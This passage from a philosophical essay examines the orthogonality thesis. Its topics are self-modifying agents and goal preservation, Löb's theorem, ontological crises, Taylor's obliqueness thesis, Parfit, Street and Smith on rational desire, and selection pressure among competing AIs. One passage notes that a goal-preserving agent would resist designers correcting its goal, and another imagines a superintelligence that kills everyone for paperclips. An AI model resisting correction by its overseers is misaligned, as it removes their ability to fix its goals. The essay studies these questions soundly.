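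Miller and colleagues think such cases refute "strong orthogonality", a term they use differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong thesis is that more or less every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, and their weak thesis is that more or less every pairing is possible in some environment. The cases don't refute the weak thesis, because in some environments an agent has no powerful neighbours to worry about. Nor do they show how much competition would change agents' goals in practice.

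### Proofs about agents that can rewrite themselves

The argument about Gandhi assumes that an agent judges the future by its present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that an agent's behaviour depends on whether it does this. They imagine a program that plays chess for rewards and discovers a bug. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

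Suppose the program has ten games left and would normally win half of them, and a win is worth 1. If it used the bug, it would have no reason to play well, and would lose every game. Three designs would value the two options like this:

| Design | Value of keeping its goal | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|
| hedonistic: judges the future by whatever goal it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| ignorant: judges by its present goal, but doesn't realise that the change would affect its play | 5 | 5 |
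| realistic: judges by its present goal and predicts its play correctly | 5 | 0 |

The hedonistic program uses the bug, the ignorant one is indifferent to using it, and the realistic one keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that every change a realistic agent makes to itself is harmless by the standards of its original utility function. They admit that it is "nearly tautological" that such agents do well by those standards. The theorem is still useful because it shows that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent keep its goal. The hedonistic program could predict and plan just as well as the realistic one.

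The theorem applies to a wide range of utility functions, which supports claim 5. But it assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do. It also assumes that the utility function depends only on the agent's actions and observations in the world, not on changes to its own program. This excludes many of the awkward goals in this section, including the wish to become compassionate by rewriting oneself. A realistic agent would also resist its designers if they realised they had given it the wrong goal.

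Real agents can't work out all the consequences of a change, so they would have to trust the reasoning of their future selves. This is difficult for an agent that acts only on what it can prove. Before building a successor that works the same way, it would want to know that whatever the successor proves is true. But by a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, no consistent system of axioms of the usual kind can prove that everything it proves is true. The agent therefore can't justify trusting a successor that uses the same axioms. It may be able to trust one that uses weaker axioms, but that successor will then need a still weaker successor of its own. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent can't even confirm that its own present reasoning is sound.

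Researchers have partial solutions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and presents two that don't. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the results at the time covered only limited ways of making decisions, such as aiming for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

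A later theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport shows that an agent that chooses its whole plan of action in advance never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the theorem assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* drops this assumption and considers an agent that learns from experience. It proves that, under certain conditions, any advantage the agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero on average over time. This doesn't guarantee that the agent's goal will last, because the average can be zero even if the agent makes a few mistakes, and a single mistaken change of goal might be permanent.

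These difficulties don't depend on what the agent wants. Löb's theorem is as much of an obstacle to an agent that wants to relieve suffering as to one that wants paperclips. Other obstacles could still affect some goals more than others. Arbital reports that Christiano gives significant probability to the view that only some goals would be stable in powerful agents with limited computing power. One reason might be that an agent can properly supervise its own retraining only if its goal is about something it senses directly. If so, human-friendly goals might be among the unstable ones.

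### What the exceptions leave

*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post, notes that Bostrom no longer called the constraints "weak" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), though he still said that they mustn't obscure the basic point. The post argues that the constraints defeat that point, because vast numbers of goals are incompatible with vast numbers of levels of intelligence.

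Arithmetic supports the post's point about numbers. Suppose we describe the world by answering 300 yes-or-no questions. There are then 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible outcomes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Now consider all the goals that count each outcome as good or bad. Almost all of them follow no pattern and can't be written down in much less than one bit of memory per outcome, so no physical agent could hold them. If "more or less any final goal" means most mathematically possible goals, Bostrom's thesis is false.

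Nobody could state one of these goals, let alone worry that a machine might have it. Armstrong's narrower thesis leaves them out but still covers counting sand, calculating pi and making paperclips. The exceptions don't favour kind goals. "As many paperclips as possible" is short, coherent and easy to check. A full account of what people care about would be far longer and might contain contradictions, so limits on memory and coherence would rule it out well before they ruled out the paperclip goal.

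## Goals stated in concepts that learning overturns

Even a short, coherent goal can be hard to apply if the things it mentions turn out not to exist. Suppose Clara is a missionary whose final goal is to save souls. After years of reading about the brain, she comes to believe that there are no souls. Her ontology, her inventory of what exists, included souls when she formed her goal but no longer does, though she hasn't concluded that saving souls is unimportant.

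De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this kind of problem an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined objects, so if the agent adopts quantum physics, it may no longer know which states of the region to aim for.

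When learning changes a concept, the effect on a goal stated in terms of it depends on whether the concept becomes more precise, splits into several candidates, or turns out to refer to nothing.

### Water, carbon and souls

Someone who wanted to bring water to a desert, and then learned that water is H₂O, would carry on as before, because H₂O is what she had wanted all along. In a similar example from Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, people value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some of them might despair because there is "really" no heat. The article recommends that they feel about the motion as they felt about the warmth, since valuable things can have parts, but it says that logic doesn't require this. An agent that stopped caring about warmth would also be consistent, and would see no reason to start again.

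When an agent learns that a concept in its goal covers several kinds of thing, it has to decide which kinds count. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent that wants as much diamond as possible and measures it by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent then learns that all carbon nuclei have six protons but some have more neutrons than others. It now has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12, still counts.

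Carbon-14 is extremely rare, but about 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13. If only carbon-12 counts as carbon, an atom in a natural diamond counts as diamond only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12. The probability of this is about 0.989⁵ ≈ 0.95. An agent that accepted only carbon-12 would therefore have a reason to sort isotopes, while one that accepted all carbon would not. Before they learned about neutrons, the two agents could have had exactly the same goal. Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some human mental abilities but not others. Even if we knew everything about a chimpanzee's brain, we would still have to decide how much to care about it.

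*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems can cause such splits themselves. Its example is "transparency", whose meaning splits once a system can produce sophisticated but made-up explanations. We might then have to choose between wanting explanations that people can follow and wanting explanations that are true.

Clara's concept of a soul refers to nothing. If she is certain of this, she expects zero saved souls in every outcome, so her goal ranks all outcomes equally and gives her no reason to do anything. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, calls such goals "warrantless" and gives the example of a system told to find the sister of someone who has no sister.

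But Clara may not be certain. Let p be her credence that there are souls, and S(a) the number she would expect action a to save if there are. Then

EU(a) = p × S(a)

Suppose preaching would save 10 souls and running a soup kitchen would save 2. When p is 0.9, preaching scores 9 and the soup kitchen 1.8. When p falls to 0.001, they score 0.01 and 0.002. Preaching scores higher for any p above zero, so if saving souls is all Clara wants, losing almost all her faith needn't change what she does. If she also wants people to have enough to eat, and this adds 1 to the soup kitchen's score, the soup kitchen scores much higher once p is small. People who lose their faith often do change their lives, which suggests that they had other final goals too, or that they don't calculate like this.

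Arbital gives an extreme example of this, a diamond-maximiser that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence for quantum physics, its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation. It might predict its camera's images very well, but Arbital says it isn't obvious how the agent would behave.

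### Going back to an earlier goal

Arbital also discusses people who once believed that heat was a fluid, called caloric, and decided that caloric was what made warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they can stop valuing warmth or look for the thing most like caloric, perhaps electricity. They can also return to the good feelings they had about warmth before they heard of caloric, and attach those to the motion of particles. According to Arbital, each response would be stable once adopted, but most people would probably find the last one most appealing.

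Clara could do the same if she first wanted to save souls because she cared about people. But then saving souls was probably never a final goal, only a means of helping them. A machine programmed from the start to save souls would have no earlier goal to go back to.

LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* treats losing faith in God as a clear human example of the problem. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) thinks it is a mild one at most, because deleting the gods from an inventory of gods, oneself, other people and matter changes little. Restating our goals in terms of particles would be much harder, since we would have to say which patterns of particles are pains and which pattern is oneself. Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house. A prankster replaces its model of household objects with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal no longer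 applies to anything in the model.

According to Wei Dai, people avoid this problem by keeping their everyday ontology for deciding what they want and using physics only when they need it for a prediction. This works well now, but it might not if people could copy their minds or merge them with others, because the everyday ontology has no clear rule for who would be who afterwards.

### Translating a goal into a new model

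De Blanc offers a procedure for carrying a goal across. Each model has a list of states the world could be in. It also gives the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and of what the agent will observe in each state. The procedure is:

1. Look for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's, and a second map in the other direction. The maps can be uncertain, so a new state may correspond to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3.
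2. Choose the two maps so that each model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree about what it will observe.
3. Give each new state s the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

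U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over every old state o

De Blanc tests this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program found the map in the second column of this table. The third column gives the values for his agent, and the last gives them for a different agent that wanted to stand in the old second place:

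| New place | Old place | Value if it wanted the right end | Value if it wanted the old second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent still goes to the right end, as we would expect. The other agent goes to the new second place, which may be a mistake. In the old corridor, the second place was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, but in the new one these are different places. If the agent had wanted to be two steps from the right end, it should now stand in the middle. Its utility function only assigned a number to each place and didn't record why the agent preferred the second one.

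De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same. Even for the corridor, his program reached several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. The method always gives an answer, because it has to match every new state with some old ones. For Clara, the answer might be to value whatever she used to take as a sign of a saved soul, such as a baptism.

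An agent that wants only certain sensations or rewards, as AIXI does, avoids the problem, because its possible inputs stay the same whatever it learns about their causes. De Blanc rejects this solution because we usually want a machine to change the world, not just its own inputs.

### Concepts that any good theory would keep

Some concepts translate better than others, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about which ones. Let X₁ and X₂ be two separate portions of a gas that has settled down, and Λ its temperature. Two conditions hold, at least approximately:

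- P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know the temperature, the details of one portion tell us nothing more about the other.
- Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). We can work out the temperature from either portion alone.

If another agent makes the same predictions about the two portions, and its concepts fully explain how the portions are connected, then those concepts determine the temperature. Each portion carries information about the temperature, and the other agent's concepts account for everything the portions share, so those concepts must carry that information too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. The other agent could use a complete description of X₁ as its only concept, so a concept is sure to translate only if we can work it out from X₁ alone, and the same goes for X₂.

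So the goal in de Blanc's first example, keeping a region at a certain temperature, is one of the most likely to survive a revolution in physics. The concept of a soul doesn't obviously meet either condition. Many concepts fall between these cases and satisfy the theorem's conditions poorly, and for some pairs of observations no concept satisfies them at all.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate into a powerful AI's ontology, and gives a probability of roughly 10–20% to Yudkowsky's view that they won't. Yudkowsky replies that he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons, because it helps everyone predict the world. He is less confident that it would share concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own mind, such as "easy to understand", and he thinks human values are full of these. If he is right, an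 AI that learned new physics could more easily keep a goal about temperature than one about human happiness.

An agent can't determine by learning alone which translation of its goal to use. *Value generalisation 2* (2026) points out that an AI can drop the concept "human" from its predictions if it predicts just as well without it, but that if its goal is to help humans, the goal still needs a successor to that concept. The agent can't discover from observations that it has chosen the wrong successor in the same way that it can discover that a prediction was wrong.

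### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor thinks problems like these undermine the whole picture of intelligence and goals as separate axes. On that picture, agents' beliefs become more alike as the agents become more intelligent, while each agent's values stay fixed. According to her obliqueness thesis, agents don't tend to divide into beliefs and values in this way. Greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but doesn't bring all agents to the same ones. Besides her arguments from money pumps and from redescribing goals as beliefs, she gives three about learning and reflection.

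Taylor argues that intelligence and goals should be correlated, because more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies and the most natural way to state a goal is in terms of one's ontology. She suggests that paperclips matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence and become a less natural category for much more intelligent ones. She adds that a goal takes less to specify if it reuses concepts the mind already has. If a mind understands temperature, a goal about temperature needs only a short pointer to that concept, whereas a goal about souls would need a description from scratch.

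Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, had already drawn the stronger conclusion that any mind capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in its values, so a paperclip-maximiser rigid enough to keep its goal would be a poor scientist. Gillis thinks people get through ontological crises because they hold their values loosely and look at things from many perspectives. The argument assumes that this is the only way through. But an agent could also do what Wei Dai thinks people do, and use one ontology for predictions and another for its goals.

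Taylor's next argument uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which a growing number of programs trade tickets on statements such as "the trillionth digit of pi is 7". A ticket pays out if a theorem-prover eventually proves the statement, and its price is the probability the method currently assigns to that statement. Programs that trade well gain money and influence.

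Tickets on statements that no proof can decide, such as Gödel's, never pay out, so two markets that start differently can end up with different prices. But traders still adjust the prices to fit when they notice that one such statement implies another.

Taylor suggests adding a symbol for how good each outcome is. Suppose the market values outcome A at 0.3 and outcome B at 0.7, and then a proof shows that A and B are the same outcome under two descriptions. The two values must become equal, but they could both end up at 0.4 or at 0.6. Taylor uses "oblique" to mean that learning can force values to change without determining what they become.

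This example assumes an agent that has to guess how good things are. An agent whose utility function only counts paperclips can use the market to predict how many each plan will produce, and new proofs will change its predictions but not its rule for counting. Taylor expects that even this agent will eventually face questions about what counts as a paperclip. That is probably true, but then the argument from logical induction depends on the argument about ontology.

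The remaining argument concerns symmetries. Someone may think she would survive only if her atoms did, then learn that there is no physical difference between one configuration of atoms and another exactly like it. She may then stop caring which atoms she has. Taylor lists several conclusions of this sort, without defending them, and says that people who have thought more about the issues accept them more often. Taylor finds it hard to explain these changes as people learning how to satisfy a fixed goal.

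People who choose to think about such questions may differ from others to begin with, so this is weak evidence that thinking changed their values. It also applies mainly to agents that treat similar things differently. The paperclip agent already counts every paperclip equally, so it has few such distinctions to give up.

### Goals that include a translation rule

A defender of orthogonality can reply that a goal may come with instructions for translating it into new concepts. De Blanc proposes that programmers define a goal in one ontology and have it translated into all the others before they switch the agent on. A commenter on Wei Dai's post suggests more simply that the agent can keep its old way of forming an everyday picture of the world and apply its old goal to that picture. Even if its theory of physics changed completely, it would still count paperclips by the same procedure.

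Taylor answers that a faithful translation requires the new ontology to agree with the old one and only add detail, and that the great changes in physics didn't meet this condition. Some distortion is unavoidable. We could choose the translation that distorts least, as de Blanc does, but that requires a measure of distortion, and Taylor thinks preferring one measure to another is itself a matter of values. She says she would change her mind if somebody found a satisfactory solution.

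This answer also helps the defender. If intelligence doesn't determine how to measure distortion, equally intelligent agents can use different measures, and each can have its measure as part of its goal from the beginning. Taylor has shown that "make paperclips" leaves a lot unspecified, so two agents that both want paperclips today might disagree after the next discovery, but she hasn't shown that neither could have settled the matter in advance.

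Taylor's argument mainly concerns how natural a pairing is. It counts against claim 6, that the pairing requires nothing extra, because translation rules take memory and thought, and more for some goals than others. It is also relevant to claim 7, about which pairings are likely. And it gives some reason to doubt claim 5, since an agent without a good rule may not keep its goal as it learns. Taylor thinks that ontological change would threaten the weak thesis only if some values were incompatible with any realistic ontology. Valuing paperclips doesn't seem to be such a case, because someone with a degree in quantum physics can still recognise a paperclip.

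The concept of a soul may be one that learning overturns, but even then, the goal of saving souls isn't clearly incompatible with believing that there are none. Suppose Clara has this goal and becomes certain that souls don't exist. If she would go straight back to saving them on learning that they do, she still has the disposition that we called a desire, though she expects nothing to trigger it. But if wanting something requires believing it possible, she only wishes there were souls to save, and her old goal can't be combined with her new beliefs.

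## Whether understanding can show a goal to be unreasonable

Clara may have had to stop wanting to save souls once she was certain that there were none. An agent that wants only paperclips is safe from that discovery, because paperclips exist. But it might discover that they aren't worth living for. People who doubt the orthogonality thesis often have an argument like this in mind:

- (a) Any sufficiently intelligent agent grasps the truths about what is worth wanting.
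- (b) One of these truths is that nobody should sacrifice everything else to make paperclips.
- (c) Anyone who grasps that truth is moved by it strongly enough not to make the sacrifice.
- (d) So no sufficiently intelligent agent sacrifices everything else to make paperclips.

If (a), (b) and (c) are true, there is a goal that no highly intelligent agent can have, so claim 4, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, is false. The words "strongly enough" are needed because an agent could feel some reluctance and make the paperclips anyway.

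### Agony on a Tuesday

According to (b), a goal can be unreasonable even if its holder is right about everything else. The usual test case is a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. No false belief explains his preference, but Parfit calls him irrational in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) because his lack of concern depends on something "purely positional, and which draws an arbitrary line".

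Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds this charge surprisingly hard to defend. He uses a simpler case, in which Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. Pain feels the same to him on both days, and his preference applies to the past as well as the future. If a rational person's preferences ignore arbitrary differences, and the day of the week is an arbitrary difference between two pains, then Garfield is irrational.

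A difference between two things is arbitrary, in this sense, if it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla isn't arbitrary, since someone who prefers it usually enjoys the taste more. But many philosophers would deny that Garfield needs a reason. Followers of Hume think there are no reasons for basic preferences. Others think a preference is permissible if there is no reason for or against it. And if it is good for people to get what they want, then Garfield's wish makes it better for him, in one way, to suffer on Tuesday. Podgorski concludes that we can call Garfield irrational only if we reject all these views. Parfit thought the irrationality was obvious enough to justify rejecting them.

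Garfield's preferences are also coherent, so a money pump wouldn't work on him. Even if intelligence tends to make preferences coherent, that gives him no reason to change his.

Even if Parfit is right about the man who ignores future Tuesdays, that doesn't establish (b). The man cares about pain but makes an exception that he can't justify, whereas the paperclip agent counts every paperclip equally. To criticise the agent, we would have to say that paperclips are the wrong thing to care about, however consistently it cares about them.

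### Street's coherent eccentric

The philosopher Sharon Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, describes and criticises her defence. Street thinks the man seems less irrational once we imagine his life in detail, and there are two ways to do this.

In Parfit's version, the man minds pain as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives, so what he wants beforehand conflicts with what he wants on the day. If on Monday he pays $50 to exchange a mild operation on Wednesday for an agonising one on Tuesday, at midnight he will gladly pay another $50 to change back. A more intelligent man would foresee this and find a surgeon who doesn't allow changes. His intelligence would make the agony more likely, because on Monday he would use it to frustrate what he will want on Tuesday.

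Street's other version, whom she calls Indy, doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while hot coals burn him. His indifference beforehand seems quite sensible, since he won't really suffer.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy isn't responding to Tuesdays at all. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. To test whether the day itself matters to him, we can offer him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine. On Tuesday, the machine would also make him believe it was Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering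 on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

This is a good objection to using Indy as a defence of the original preference. But it relies on our finding the choice of Tuesday irrational, and a coherent eccentric who made that choice would not share our reaction. Street can say that the eccentric's preference is very strange but that he has made no mistake. On that view, (b) is false, because what is worth wanting depends on what an agent already cares about, and a coherent agent could care only about paperclips.

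Bostrom doesn't have to choose between Parfit and Street. He can accept that the man is irrational and still deny (a), because the man who finds the strict surgeon is an excellent planner. Bostrom adds that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain, even about means.

### Would fully rational agents agree?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that everyone whose desires were immune to rational criticism would want the same things. He meant every possible being, since agreement among actual people might be an accident. Even if everyone alive wanted only as much pleasure as possible, there could have been other people who wanted something else. So if Smith was right, a fully rational agent would want nothing but paperclips only if every possible fully rational agent did.

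Smith knew that making desires informed and coherent wouldn't be enough to produce this agreement, because people can coherently want very different things. He relied instead on the claim that a person who believes something is desirable, but doesn't want it, is to that extent incoherent. So if better arguments led everyone to the same beliefs about what is desirable, their desires would converge too. He expected more people to take part in such arguments as religious thinking declined and critical thinking improved.

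Even this would support (c) only for rational agents. In his argument from depression, Smith himself assumes that people can judge that they ought to act and yet have no motivation to do so.

In his 2024 paper, Smith says his case for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each has considered the other's arguments, found reasons to reject them, and brought his own beliefs and desires into balance. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, wanting the best total outcome, while Shcanlon wants people to act on principles they could agree on.

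If one of them is reasoning badly, we need to identify his mistake. We can't say that he started from false beliefs about what is desirable, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to show which of these beliefs are true. In 1994 Smith blamed such disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now accepts that he couldn't define these faults without assuming the answer.

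This is a problem for (a) as well. If two excellent reasoners can start from different values and each reach a stable position, we can't assume that greater skill at reasoning would lead them to agree. One of them may have found the truth, but his skill doesn't explain why he found it and the other didn't.

### What makes an agent a good one

Smith's new argument begins with what agents are. Some kinds of things come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite feeds on a host and harms it, so a good parasite, in a non-moral sense, is one that does this well. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on them, so we can likewise rank them by how well they do this.

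At the top of the ranking is the ideal agent, which does what it has most reason to do, and does so robustly. It would succeed in other circumstances too, and its success is no accident. Smith uses robustness to compare theories about what reasons agents have:

1. On a Humean theory, an agent has reason to do whatever would satisfy the desires it would have if they were coherent and it knew how to satisfy them.
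2. An ideal agent of this kind can easily fail. Its present self may ruin the plans of its future self, and other agents may get in its way unless they happen to want compatible things, are weaker than it is, or live too far away to interfere.
3. Suppose instead that every ideal agent has the two desires Smith attributes to it, to help other agents and not to interfere with them. Suppose also that an agent without these desires is open to rational criticism, and that ideal agents live among other ideal agents.
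4. Then an ideal agent's success is more secure, so we should prefer this theory to the Humean one.

The last step relies largely on self-control. Smith imagines an agent that pinches itself whenever it notices that it doesn't want to do what it believes it has most reason to do, and the pain brings its desires into line with that belief. On Smith's theory, unlike the Humean theory, a coherent agent that doesn't mind interfering with others has something to correct, so self-control could still stop it from interfering if its concern for others lapsed.

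The new theory can explain what is wrong with the man in Parfit's version. On Monday he arranges agony for himself that he will desperately want to escape on Tuesday, so he interferes with his own later desires. This explanation applies less easily to Garfield, whose preference never changes. The paperclip agent doesn't work against its future self either, and it fails to meet Smith's standard only because it has no concern for other agents.

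But the agreement that Smith now defends is much more limited. Ideal agents share the desires to help and not to interfere, and beyond that they can want whatever they like. One of them could love paperclips for their own sake, as long as it didn't make them from steel that someone else was using to build a hospital. Smith also admits that his argument is very vague about how much weight the shared desires should have, and he postpones showing that his theory is better than every alternative.

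Smith's argument also doesn't show that an intelligent agent must become ideal. The paperclip agent can agree that its success would be fragile among stronger rivals. That gives it a reason to make alliances, build defences and keep its promises while doing so helps it make more paperclips, but not to care about its allies for their own sake. Self-control of the kind Smith describes wouldn't change this unless the agent already believed that it had most reason to help others and was disposed to correct itself. Since an ideal agent must have ideal neighbours, no agent could become ideal just by becoming more intelligent.

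### Why the thesis isn't obvious

There is a reasonable case for (a), though it has looked weak so far. We don't expect a machine far more intelligent than any human to be good at engineering and hopeless at algebra. It would presumably know that there can't be a married bachelor, though it can't see or touch that fact. If there are also truths about what is worth wanting, it would be odd if its general ability to reason didn't let it discover them too.

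We can't answer this question by imagining a brilliant paperclip-maximiser. We can also imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, but we would still expect a much more intelligent biologist to accept it. The existence of clever psychopaths doesn't answer it either. An opponent of the thesis can reply that even psychopaths care about their own suffering, and that it takes a difficult argument to see why other people's suffering matters just as much. Perhaps no psychopath has been intelligent enough to follow that argument to the end.

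Human history also offers some support for the idea that a machine might give up the goal it started with. Evolution favoured people who had many children, yet people use contraception. People also abandon some of the prejudices they grew up with after reflecting on them.

These points are good reasons not to treat the thesis as obvious, but each has a weakness. Unlike bad arithmetic, a mistake about what is worth wanting need not lead to any false predictions. The man who ignores future Tuesdays has no ordinary fact left to learn, so anyone who assumes that an intelligent agent would see his mistake is already assuming much of what (a) was meant to establish. And people who reject an inherited prejudice may be relying on something else they already care about, such as fairness, whereas an agent that cares only about paperclips has no other concern to rely on.

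The case is also mostly about what would probably happen. Even if most superintelligent agents would give up paperclips as a goal, claim 4 would still be true as long as one of them wouldn't.

### Understanding without caring

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that opponents of the thesis confuse moral understanding with moral motivation. The thesis is compatible with a superintelligent machine that writes the best ethics papers in the world and answers every question about what it ought to do, but wants only paperclips. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that since human beings can ask whether their goals make sense, a superintelligence could too. Dung agrees, but says that it might have no motive to change its goal, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

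This reply rejects (c) and depends on the principle that something can motivate an agent only if it serves a goal the agent already has. That principle is close to what Sinhababu calls "Desire Out? Desire In!", which is stronger than the bare Humean theory. Anyone who agrees with Nagel that a belief alone can produce a new desire will reject the principle.

People do seem to revise their final goals, which counts against the principle. Dung suggests that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is hard to accept, because a father's wish for his daughter to do well for her own sake would then no longer count as a final goal. Dung also suggests, more plausibly, that reasoning may be able to change final goals in human beings but not in machines, if something separate from the machine's reasoning sets its goals.

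An opponent can try to make (c) true by definition. According to strong internalism, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If this view is right, and there are moral truths that a superintelligence would know, it seems to follow that the superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

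Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Many also allow that other motives can defeat the moral one. Dung argues that even strong internalism isn't comforting. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and have no inclination to follow it. They say that she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong. They can say the same about a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips.

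His reply shows that the original argument uses "grasp" in two senses. In the first, grasping a moral truth means being able to state it, explain it and predict what follows from it. High intelligence may well bring that ability, but the professor has it and is unmoved. In the second, nobody grasps a moral truth unless it moves them. Then (c) holds, but the professor's intelligence gives us no reason to think she grasps the truth. In McDowell's sense, a kind person sees something that the professor misses, but this would help the argument only if planning well required seeing it.

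Dung thinks opponents would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He says none of the arguments he considers attempts this, but the philosopher Peter Railton may come closer than Dung allows. Railton suggests, partly from evidence about psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. This hypothesis is the kind of connection Dung asks for if responding to someone's pain means being moved by it, but not if it only means detecting it, because Dung is right that a machine could detect pain and not care. Railton also doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would have to learn this way.

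## What selection and training do to pairings of ability and goal

Railton's suggestion is about how minds acquire their abilities. It could be true of nearly every mind that will ever exist, even if a brilliant agent that wants only paperclips is possible. Such an agent might almost never arise, or it might arise and then lose to agents with other goals. This matters for claims 5 to 7, which are about whether an agent can keep a pairing of intelligence and goal, what disadvantages the pairing brings and how likely it is.

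### Would a love of intelligence win?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, accepts that a genius paperclip-maximiser could exist, and that a very intelligent agent could understand human morality without caring about it. But it argues that if agents improve themselves and compete for long enough, the winners will tend to be those that want intelligence for its own sake. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Land. An agent with almost any goal has reason to protect itself, gather resources and become more intelligent. Land thinks selection turns these means into final goals, with intelligence the highest because it improves all the other means.

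The main argument is that keeping its goal burdens the paperclip agent. The agent has to keep its concept of a paperclip usable each time its theory of physics changes, go on caring about paperclips after learning that it acquired this goal by accident, and turn down changes to itself that would make it more competitive. It has to do this while holding off rivals that don't have these burdens.

Even a small competitive disadvantage could be decisive. Suppose there are as many paperclip agents as rivals, but the paperclip agents' growth factor is 1% smaller in each round of competition. After 500 rounds, the ratio of paperclip agents to rivals will be 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066, or about seven for every thousand. With no disadvantage, the two groups stay equal however long they compete. The argument therefore works only if the disadvantage is real and permanent. Christiano also took such disadvantages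 seriously, but he thought human values were much more likely to suffer from them than the goal of making paperclips was.

Defenders of orthogonality reply that an agent with any goal can value intelligence as a means, just as the paperclip agent would study electromagnetism. The essay grants this but argues that selection also tests whether an agent's motives survive reflection and surprises. That is a fair point about claim 5, but it doesn't show that a love of intelligence would survive those tests any better. "Intelligence" is hardly more precise than "paperclip", and two agents that wanted it might later disagree about whether speed, memory or good judgement counted.

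Valuing intelligence for its own sake can also put an agent at a disadvantage. Such an agent may improve its planning again when a shield or a second power station would do more to keep it alive, whereas a far-sighted paperclip agent would choose whichever helped it most. Selection favors as much intelligence as helps an agent last and spread, which may not be very much. One commenter on the essay points out that ants are enormously successful, and suggests that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replies that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This may be true of ants, but programs that copy each other's useful tricks could adapt much faster.

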